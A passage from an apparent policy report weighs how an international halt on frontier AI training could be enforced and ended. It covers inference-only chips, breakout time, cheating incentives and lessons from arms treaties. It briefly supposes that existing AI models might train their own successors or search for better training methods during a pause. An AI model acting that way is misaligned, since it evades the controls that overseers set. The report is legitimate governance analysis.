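The strongest case that a halt could endure is in a working paper of October 2026, in which more than two dozen authors propose a "hardwired" pause. They propose to replace the chips that can train new models, so that inspectors would eventually have far less to watch. The authors include Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, all at Berkeley, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who campaigns for an indefinite moratorium on AI development.

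Governments would have factories stop making training-capable chips and make inference-only chips instead. These would run finished models efficiently but be impractical for training new ones. Until there were enough of them, governments would register the existing chips and verify that nobody was using them for training. As the new chips became available, governments would phase out the old ones.

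Inference-only chips are possible because training needs operations that inference does not, such as calculating how each weight should change and storing the new values. Holliday told Nautilus that such a chip would restrict the operations needed for training, and that manufacturers could make it run only approved models. Krueger (2026) writes in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that nobody could use these chips to advance the frontier, even if they were stolen or smuggled.

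A stricter version would build one approved model's weights into the chip's circuits. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes such a chip, although its purpose is to save energy. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write that model-specific chips already exist but have limited appeal because new models replace old ones quickly. A pause would make them a better investment.

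The plan depends on the chip supply chain having very few suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss, and the industry gets its refined rare earths and high-purity quartz from only a few places. China has tried hard to build its own supply chain. Fithian says China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of new chips.

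### How long the hardwired pause could last

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday claim that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. They concede that training a small model on a single computer may be undetectable. They are concerned about models well beyond Astra, and expect training one to take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. Anyone doing this covertly would have to acquire that many chips and then persuade the world that the chips were being used for something else. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

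This is a good argument about the first few years, but more efficient algorithms could weaken it within the decade. Fithian's figures imply that Astra took roughly 40,000 chip-years, or 40,000 chips running for a year. If the computing power required fell by a factor of 1.5 each year, matching Astra after ten years would take about 700 chip-years. If it fell by a factor of 3 each year, matching Astra would take less than one. A dangerous model might need far more computing power than Astra did, but at the faster rate each tenfold increase in the requirement would add only about two years. The claim of a decade therefore seems to depend on either much slower algorithmic progress or almost complete control of the old chips.

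Krueger reports that more than 99.9% of existing chips could be located and governed, according to the team's analysis. Nobody has carried out such a census, so this is an estimate of what governments could achieve. Even the last 0.1% could matter, because it comes to 10,000 H100-equivalents for every ten million in the world. At the training speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would take about four years to match the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the efficiency example, but only three days to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. A census that accurate could greatly delay a rival trying to overtake the frontier, if efficiency did not improve much, but it could not guarantee that nobody exceeded the treaty's much lower limit.

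The researchers also assume that the United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can verify that the other is pausing too. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that leaders may lack the patience for a long pause, that inspectors would have to monitor chip factories strictly, and that developers of approved models could become monopolists unless regulators stopped them.

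One response to the worry about cheating draws on game theory. Governments would deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheated would gain now but could lose much more later if the agreement collapsed. This reasoning is strongest when the gain from cheating is temporary. It is weaker if a covert project might produce superintelligence, because a government that expected to control the superintelligence might not fear retaliation.

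### Objections to inference-only chips

Some chips sold for inference can also train models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an example using Amazon's Inferentia, and warns that people would try hard to overcome any restrictions. Designers could make chips especially inefficient at training, for instance by fixing the order of their operations. The same report rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years. Until factories had made enough of these chips, the pause would still rely on the inspections that the chips are meant to replace.

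A further objection is that more inference can make AI more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can show frontier-level abilities if it reasons for longer, makes many attempts at a problem or works within a system of agents. A world that made large numbers of inference-only chips would have plenty of capacity for this. Holliday replies that such chips would prevent existing models from training their own successors. But those models could still look for better training methods, so a hardwired pause might also need controls on inference.

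The supply chain might not stay concentrated either. A pause would give any state that distrusted it a reason to develop its own chip industry. Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, and Fithian thinks the United States or China would find it very hard to build a complete supply chain in secret if the other's intelligence services were looking for one. These points support a ten-year pause better than a permanent one.

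The researchers would also allow "scientific preserves", where training-capable chips could be used for declared and transparent research under international governance. This would reduce the harm to science but leave a stock of chips that the host country could seize. The country would gain less from a seizure if the preserves were smaller.

### Closing factories to lengthen breakout time

*AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes making breakout time itself a target. It borrows the idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the essay proposes a target of two to three years, to leave a real margin of at least a year. It argues that any estimate could be badly wrong because each advance in AI can speed up the next.

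The same inspectors are more likely to discover a covert project if the breakout time is longer. At the monitoring rate that deters cheating in Gan's example, they have a 32% chance of discovering a one-year project and a 68% chance of discovering a three-year project.

Governments could lengthen breakout time by limiting chips or by limiting the models a covert project could start from. In the essay's example, allowing a weaker model and twice as many chips might give the same breakout time as allowing a stronger model. The author thinks fully automated AI research, one of the essay's danger thresholds, is only a year or two away at current rates, and so leans towards destroying the weights of the most capable models, including GPT-6. If someone later leaked a more efficient method, the authority in charge could lower the permitted level again. But governments cannot verify that every copy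 of a model is gone, and the author estimates that freely available models are only six to eight months behind the best. Governments would therefore have to rely mainly on limiting chips.

The essay proposes limiting the supply of chips by putting ASML under strict oversight or stopping its production. ASML makes only about 60 extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines a year, which cost $200 million to $400 million each. Stopping production would limit the chip industry's growth, but machines already in factories could keep making chips.

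*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes dismantling chip factories as well as the chips. It points to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose expertise is spread across the company so that no single employee could reproduce it. If TSMC's staff dispersed, rebuilding the factories might take many years.

The hardwired pause is less drastic, and probably easier to reverse. A country that controlled a working factory could try to switch it from inference-only chips back to training chips. Dismantling the factories would make the breakout time much longer, but the world would lose the new inference chips and, depending on how far governments went, advanced chips for phones and other computers. Those losses would give governments more reason to abandon the agreement.

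### Keeping or abandoning a failing agreement

Leaders who believed that a covert project was close to superintelligence would have to choose between keeping the agreement and ending it to build first, as MIRI's draft describes. In Gan's model, a government that discovers a rival's project will restart its own if the influence it expects to regain, allowing for the chance that nobody survives, is worth more than the extra cost and danger. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if one country advances and 40% if both race, and restarting is worthwhile. If the risk from a race were above about 53% and the other numbers were unchanged, restarting would not be worthwhile.

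Leaders who think an AI race would very probably end in disaster should keep their own development paused even after discovering a violation. But if their rivals knew this, the threat to restart development would not deter those rivals from cheating. A treaty based on the belief that a race would be disastrous therefore needs another deterrent, which may be why MIRI's draft treaty also provides for sanctions and sabotage.

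The model also assumes that every discovery is genuine, but real leaders would have to act on uncertain intelligence. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival has a covert project, and that the intelligence services would raise an alarm in 80% of cases where a project existed and 10% of cases where none did. After an alarm, the chance that the project was real would be only 14%. A government that left the treaty because of the alarm would usually be abandoning an agreement that its rival was keeping.

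A long breakout time would let governments demand an inspection and gather more evidence before deciding how to respond. If both sides had phased out their training chips, neither could quickly start a race. But if one had secretly kept enough of them, the other might discover the violation and be unable to win that race.

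## The case for and against permanent restrictions

Even if governments could catch every covert project and keep every dangerous method out of use, they would still have to decide whether to keep the restrictions forever. An argument for lifting the limit on training may not justify ending inspections, so it matters whether each argument is about the limit or the inspections.

### Aguirre's closed gates

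Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that developers should not build some kinds of AI at all. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he calls on humanity to close the "gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and especially to superintelligence. He uses AGI to mean AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose. He wants developers to build powerful, trustworthy tools instead, so that AI does not become "a new species that replaces and eventually supplants us". Aguirre compares these limits with the lines governments have drawn around weapons of mass destruction, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans.

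Solving alignment would not fully answer that worry. AI that reliably did what its developers intended could still take over most of the work and decisions that people now consider theirs. Aguirre's argument could therefore support a ban that remains in place after alignment is solved.

But in the essay's conclusion, Aguirre writes that going further remains an option "with strong safety guarantees and after a meaningful global dialogue". Scher and colleagues cite a public statement that sets similar conditions of safety and consent. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

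Either condition could still make the restrictions permanent. Nobody may ever be able to guarantee that a superintelligence is safe, or people may prefer a world without one. Aguirre's approach leaves that choice to the people alive at the time, which makes it easier to defend than a ban meant to bind every later generation.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes an argument for permanent surveillance that does not depend on AI. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

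Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make, for example by sending a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world, so sooner or later someone would have destroyed a city.

Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad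 as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

He considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. Governments could restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals far more effectively, or govern relations between states. He finds the first two inadequate as general solutions, which leaves policing and global governance. Restrictions would not stop some dangerous ideas from spreading, and making most people peaceful would not be enough if one person could destroy a city.

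As an extreme example, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software would scan the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He argues that governments may need to build such a system before they know of a particular threat, because it would take years to set up and a black ball might come with little warning.

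Monitoring AI chips would be much less intrusive, as long as dangerous training needs large clusters. Bostrom mentions AI as a possible source of a different kind of vulnerability, in which powerful states have strong incentives to use a technology destructively. The remedy would be global governance with inspections as intrusive as necessary, which would not require cameras on every citizen. But if more efficient methods let people train dangerous AI on home computers, the situation would be much closer to that of easy bombs.

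The hypothesis gives little support to a broad permanent limit. Bostrom thinks that stopping technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe, though he accepts narrow restrictions on especially dangerous research. In his scheme, policing and global governance would make it safe for research to continue. The surveillance need not last forever, since a vulnerability ends when protection against it becomes affordable. It would have to be permanent only if no such protection were possible.

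Bostrom also has reservations about the surveillance. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and help a majority impose its views, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues only that the chance of a vulnerable world is a reason for stronger policing and governance, and that the reason grows with that chance.

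### Yudkowsky and Soares on staying as we are

Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban on superintelligence, but they oppose making it permanent. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they accept that humanity could in theory stay at its present level of competence forever, but they guess that this would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". Even if it did not, they would consider it a poor choice, because they think humanity's descendants deserve to become whatever they wish and to build a civilisation among the stars.

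The guess about draconian control is about more than AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if a ban on superintelligence held for several decades, genetic engineering would produce significantly smarter people. Keeping humanity as it is would mean preventing that too. A permanent ban on superintelligence alone would need less control, although MIRI's proposed research restrictions would already limit what people may study, teach and publish.

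Their value judgement is also a weaker argument against a narrow ban. If people could enhance themselves and settle other planets without superintelligence, a permanent ban would deprive them only of what superintelligence alone could provide. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that much smarter people could eventually build superintelligence safely, and then there would be no reason to forbid it. Someone who shares Aguirre's worry about being replaced might still disagree.

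They reject the idea that humanity must either accept the risks of AI now or stay on one planet until it dies out. They can therefore answer the objection that a long ban would end progress, since a ban that ends after 50 years need not reduce what humanity can eventually achieve.

### The cost of delay to people now alive

Those 50 years would still matter to people who died during them. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might be able to cure most diseases and reverse ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with heart disease deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation. His calculations count only people who already exist.

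The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, launching increases life expectancy when

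(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die before it happens. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with no allowance for a preference for the near future:

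| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

A short formula reproduces these delays. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m1 the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and k the rate at which safety research reduces the risk (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

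(m0 − m1) / (m0 + k).

If the risk of killing everyone falls by 10% a year, then in the model launching becomes the better choice once that risk is down to about 19%, because 2.5% of people would otherwise die in each further year of waiting.

In this version, a permanent ban is best only if the risk is above 97% and safety research achieves nothing. In one of Bostrom's variants, people value each future year 3% less than the one before, so distant centuries of life count for much less. A permanent ban is then best at any risk above about 44% if safety research achieves nothing. If the risk instead starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, this discounting raises the best delay from 14 years to 76. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to 27 years.

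Yudkowsky and Soares consider disaster almost certain with current methods. In the table, an initial risk of 99% gives a delay of 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and 36 years if it falls by 1%. MIRI's draft treaty would allow the halt to last for decades. Someone who accepts MIRI's estimate of the danger can therefore support a halt of that length even using a model that ignores future generations.

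Bostrom would prefer to do most of the waiting after developers become able to build AGI. In a more detailed version of the model, safety improves fastest just after that point, because researchers can then study the real system. If the risk is 20% when the present wait begins, the best pause at that later stage lasts between zero and 1.3 years, depending on the scenario. This result depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. Yudkowsky and Soares think the scientific community relies too much on trial and error to solve a problem that it must get right on the first attempt.

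### Objections to the cost-of-delay argument

Life expectancy is a poor guide to which gambles people should accept. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. He accounts for this by valuing each extra year less the longer a life already is, but this usually changes the best delays in his calculations only modestly.

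People also care about things that the model leaves out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader mentioned wanting one's children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The reader also expected people to use the paper to justify faster AI development despite its caveats. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people is not the view he would endorse all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

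Waiting for superintelligence would also be less harmful if medicine improved without it. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today. MIRI's draft leaves research on drug discovery unrestricted, so a halt might delay such a breakthrough but would not rule it out.

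Whether future generations count makes the biggest difference to the case for long restrictions. Suppose a good future would last a million years, with every year equally valuable. Delaying it by a century would lose one ten-thousandth of its value, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points. Bostrom acknowledges that if future generations count, even very long delays can in theory be best.

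But other dangers continue during the delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs them against the danger from AI. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If other dangers have a yearly chance b of ending civilisation, and the risk from AI falls at a yearly rate k, waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI has fallen to b / (b + k). For example, if b is 0.1% and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 29 years, and the risk at launch would be just under 1%. Bostrom's model gives a delay of eight months for the same risk from AI.

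Concern for the larger future therefore supports a much longer halt than concern for existing people alone does. It is still a reason against a permanent halt, as long as safety keeps improving and superintelligence would add something to that future. If safety research stalled while the risk was high, ending the halt could destroy that future.

### Surveillance and entrenched power

The economist Bryan Caplan worries about the governments that would enforce such restrictions. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) considers whether a totalitarian world government could arise and endure. In an excerpt on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% chance that one will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He warns people who want countries to unite against global dangers that "unification itself is the greater threat".

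*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, attributes the end of earlier totalitarian states mostly to war, resistance and failed successions. A world government would have no foreign rival to defeat it, and permanent surveillance could help it suppress resistance. Its subjects would also have no freer country to compare with their own.

Caplan's 5% is, as he acknowledges, a guess, and it covers every route to such a government, so it does not measure the danger from an AI treaty. In 2008, nuclear war was the only risk in the book containing his chapter that worried him, though the book also covered AI, and he had never lost sleep over totalitarianism. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction could accept his warning and still favour a treaty. If a treaty halved that chance but added one percentage point to the chance of lasting tyranny, it would be worthwhile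 unless the tyranny were more than five times as bad as extinction.

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they think the current trajectory carries more risk because governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and repression. *Stable totalitarianism* also lists advanced AI, surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare among the technologies that might let a totalitarian state make its rule permanent. A halt would keep the most powerful of these tools from every government, including those enforcing the halt.

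This reply is plausible, but Scher and colleagues do not estimate either risk. The reply is strongest for AI that does not yet exist. A government could already use existing models to analyse recordings or messages, and a halt would do little to prevent this because the draft treaty would leave those models in use.

The treaty would also fall well short of a world government. The United States and China would remain rivals, each with its own intelligence services and a veto on the council, so neither could easily use the inspectors against the other. Smaller countries would have less protection, because the two could agree to impose sanctions on them or destroy their hardware. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom warns that enforcing an international ban could eventually lead to some kind of global totalitarian system. But he also thinks a verified ban on all new frontier systems might avoid the dangers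 of national bans that exempt the military, including secret weapons work and AI-assisted coups.

The longer an inspection system lasts, the more likely it is that some government or faction will capture it, just as evasion becomes more likely over time. A temporary system would be exposed for less time, though a faction that had captured it might refuse to let it end.

### Keeping the inspectors after raising the limit

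If governments raised the limit but kept the inspectors, most of the harm from delay would disappear. Checking that a permitted training run matches its developer's declaration does not delay a cure unless approval is slow. Inspections also would not prevent people from exploring the stars or changing their descendants. These arguments count against a permanent limit but hardly against permanent monitoring.

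The objection that monitoring is draconian applies when inspectors must watch ordinary people. Inspecting a few thousand data centres would burden their owners, while inspecting home computers would affect almost everyone. Raising the limit on training runs might not help if the runs still forbidden could also be done on a home computer. Restrictions on research are a separate intrusion, and governments could stop interviewing researchers and still count chips.

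Caplan's worry applies directly to monitoring. A government could misuse a surveillance system whether the limit was 10^24 FLOP or a thousand times higher, and the danger would grow with the amount of personal information the system collected. This danger is a reason to monitor hardware rather than people for as long as monitoring hardware is enough.

Permanent monitoring could also make the limit harder to lift. Bostrom warns that a pause meant to be brief might become a permanent ban, or that governments might extend it indefinitely without ever deciding to make it permanent. He thinks this risk is greater under a tightly enforced global agreement, because AI development could not continue elsewhere. He also thinks a national ban is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it grows out of a mass movement against the very idea of superintelligence.

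## How earlier arms treaties and inspection regimes ended

Governments have never had to wind down an AI treaty, but they have ended several arms treaties and inspection regimes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys how arms and environmental agreements can end, and finds that none of them sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has served its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early. The survey leaves out the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq, both of which had a planned end.

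### What international law allows

The general rules for ending treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty to end as its own text provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Even an AI treaty written to be permanent could therefore end whenever all its members agreed to end it.

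Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties whose text doesn't mention ending or withdrawal. A state may leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. If withdrawal is allowed, the default notice period is twelve months, as Huysmans and Crombez (2016) note in *Exit Clauses*. An AI treaty without an exit clause would therefore be harder to leave lawfully.

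Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks the most likely trigger would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have. But if the negotiators had discussed that danger, a member could hardly call it unforeseen. The same applies to better algorithms and new kinds of AI, which Scher and colleagues discuss at length in MIRI's draft. Huysmans and Crombez add that legal scholars disagree about whether Article 62 is valid and usable in practice. Drafters who want members to be able to leave in such cases would do better to include a right to withdraw in the treaty.

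### Treaties that ended by notice or on a date

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of warships. It allowed Japan 315,000 tons of battleships and similar vessels, and the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each. The treaty would last until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone on two years' notice, without giving a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. Finke incorrectly places Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period, which would have been 1946.

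Two years' notice was reasonable when the weapons were battleships. Japan's *Yamato*, which was far larger than the naval treaty would have allowed, entered service in December 1941, five years after the limits ended. But Finke cites a frontier data centre built in about four months, and a state leaving an AI treaty might already have the chips. If training efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed to train a dangerous model would also fall to a ninth over the two-year notice period.

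The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Its duration was unlimited, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states, and the United States left in June 2002, ending the treaty after thirty years. Because each side judged its own supreme interests, Russia could object to the withdrawal but not block it.

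Russia was in no immediate danger, because the United States needed years to build new defences and Russia had enough warheads to overwhelm them. If a country left an AI treaty when it was close to superintelligence, its rival might have no such protection.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It had a ten-year term, which the two governments extended in 2021 by the maximum of five years. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia had offered to keep the warhead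 limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States did not take up the offer, because it was unwilling to limit its arsenal while China's was growing. By October, the two countries had neither formal arms limits nor talks about new ones for the first time since the 1970s, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

Monitoring therefore ended before the limits did. In an AI halt, the safe order would be to end the limits first and monitoring later. The loss of monitoring was less serious for nuclear weapons than it would be for AI, because satellites can still count missile silos and submarines. Satellites can also show that a data centre exists, but not whether it is training a forbidden model.

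New START also ended partly because of a country that had never joined it. An AI treaty between the United States and China could face the same problem if a third country began to catch up.

### What the data on withdrawal clauses show

These are the terms of some treaties in Finke's survey. He gives the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but the treaty requires three.

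| Treaty | Duration | Notice needed to withdraw | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Ended for everyone after Japan's notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then indefinite | 3 months | In force; North Korea's withdrawal is disputed |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | Ended when the United States left in 2002 |
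| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | In force; nobody has withdrawn |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | In force; the United States has withdrawn twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | In force; no nuclear-armed state has joined |

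In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Koremenos and Nau studied withdrawal clauses in agreements on many subjects. Finke calculates that four months' notice would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements they analysed, so most require longer. Three of the weapons treaties in the table require only three months. According to Huysmans and Crombez, Koremenos later found that more than half of the agreements in her sample required more or less than the default twelve months' notice.

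A withdrawal clause can make a treaty stronger, because governments are more willing to join one they can leave. A long notice period also reduces the gain from leaving, since the other members have time to respond. Peacock et al. (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, cite Koremenos and Nau for the view that long notice periods may discourage free-riding. This is a theory about incentives, and most of the agreements it is based on are nothing like an AI halt. A state that feared a rival outside the treaty would want a short notice period for itself and a long one for everybody else. Finke chooses a notice period of four months.

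The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has an unusual restriction on withdrawal: a member involved in an armed conflict when its withdrawal notice expires remains bound until the conflict ends. An equivalent rule for AI might prevent a government from leaving in the middle of a crisis, when it would be most tempted to race. But no state has tested the nuclear rule, and the countries that have accepted it have no nuclear weapons.

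*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* analyses withdrawals between 1815 and 2014 and finds that a single departure generally does not affect an organisation's survival, although the danger grows as the share of departing members rises. Organisations tend to survive even when a regional hegemon leaves, and many hegemons later return, often after reforms. The United States partly followed this pattern when it left the Paris Agreement, rejoined and left again. An AI treaty built around two countries would be more fragile. If either left, the other would have little reason to keep its own development paused, and any model trained during the absence would still exist when the departing state returned.

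### Iraq: a condition that nobody ever certified

UN weapons inspections in Iraq began after the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council's ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. An embargo on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done so. This was a relaxation condition in this report's terms, but it applied to the embargo, not the weapons ban. Longer-term monitoring would continue until the Council decided otherwise.

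The Council never agreed that Iraq had met the condition. Inspectors destroyed large quantities of weapons but could not account for everything Iraq had made, and Iraq obstructed them. Iraq also had reason to doubt that cooperation would end the sanctions, because in 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the argument that they should end if Iraq complied on weapons. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned only in November 2002. They left again in March 2003, days before the American-led invasion.

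The Council lifted most of the sanctions two months later because Iraq had a different government, not because inspectors had reached a finding. American search teams then found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The UN inspectorate had almost nothing to inspect but continued to exist until the Council ended its mandate in June 2007. Russia abstained, objecting that there was still no clear answer about Iraq's weapons.

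Restrictions can therefore stay in place even when the facts satisfy the condition for relaxing them. Inspectors in Iraq would have had to prove that nothing remained, and AI inspectors would have the same problem with secret research. Iraq also had little incentive to comply, because a single permanent member of the Security Council could block the reward.

The comparison with Iraq is weaker in other respects. The Security Council imposed inspections on a country that had just lost a war, and nobody could impose them on the United States or China. Searchers eventually settled the question of Iraq's weapons after an invasion gave them access to the whole country, but governments could not use an invasion to settle a dispute about a secret AI project in a nuclear-armed state.

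### The planned end of the Iran deal

The 2015 deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was between Iran and six powers: China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were to check that it kept to those limits. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty, but the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed it and made parts of it binding.

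Some of the remaining UN restrictions would lapse on a fixed date, or earlier if the IAEA reached the Broader Conclusion, a finding that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities. Iran's own limits had only fixed terms.

| Measure | Planned end |
|---|---|
| UN restrictions on arms transfers | 5 years, or the Broader Conclusion if earlier |
| UN restrictions on missile technology, and asset freezes | 8 years, or the Broader Conclusion if earlier |
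| UN approval of nuclear-related exports to Iran | 10 years; after an earlier Broader Conclusion, exporters would only have to notify the UN |
| Limit of 5,060 centrifuges at Iran's main enrichment plant | 10 years |
| Limits on enrichment (3.67%) and on the uranium stockpile (300 kg) | 15 years |
| Surveillance of key centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

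The time limits on the UN measures ran from October 2015, and those on Iran's commitments mostly from January 2016, when inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. The limits on enrichment would have ended in 2031, and the last special monitoring in 2041. This is the order that would suit an AI halt, with inspectors staying for years after the limits ended.

The European External Action Service's *Annex V* set out what would happen at the eight-year point, called Transition Day. The European Union would lift more of its sanctions, the United States would seek legislation to end some of its own, and Iran would seek to ratify the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Sanctions relief would thus have come with more permanent monitoring.

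Taken literally, Finke's finding still holds. The Broader Conclusion would not have ended the whole deal, or even raised the limit on centrifuges, and Resolution 2231 would expire after ten years whatever inspectors had found. But the deal did make the easing of some restrictions depend on inspectors' findings, so the idea is less novel than his survey suggests. The Security Council wrote in the resolution that the deal should not be treated as a legal precedent, but negotiators could still borrow its structure.

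The Iranian clauses applied on the date or the finding, "whichever is earlier", which protected Iran from restrictions that might otherwise never end. In an AI treaty, the same wording would lift the halt on the date even if alignment remained unsolved, so drafters would need to change it. If the clause applied on whichever was later, the treaty would not allow the halt to end before the finding, but the halt could become permanent because the finding might never come.

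The finding needed to lift an AI halt would also differ in kind from the Broader Conclusion. That conclusion is about whether a particular country is behaving as it promised, which inspectors can investigate by measuring uranium and visiting sites. Lifting an AI halt would depend mainly on whether anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely. That is a scientific question, and confirming that every chip is where it should be would not help answer it.

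### What happened in 2025

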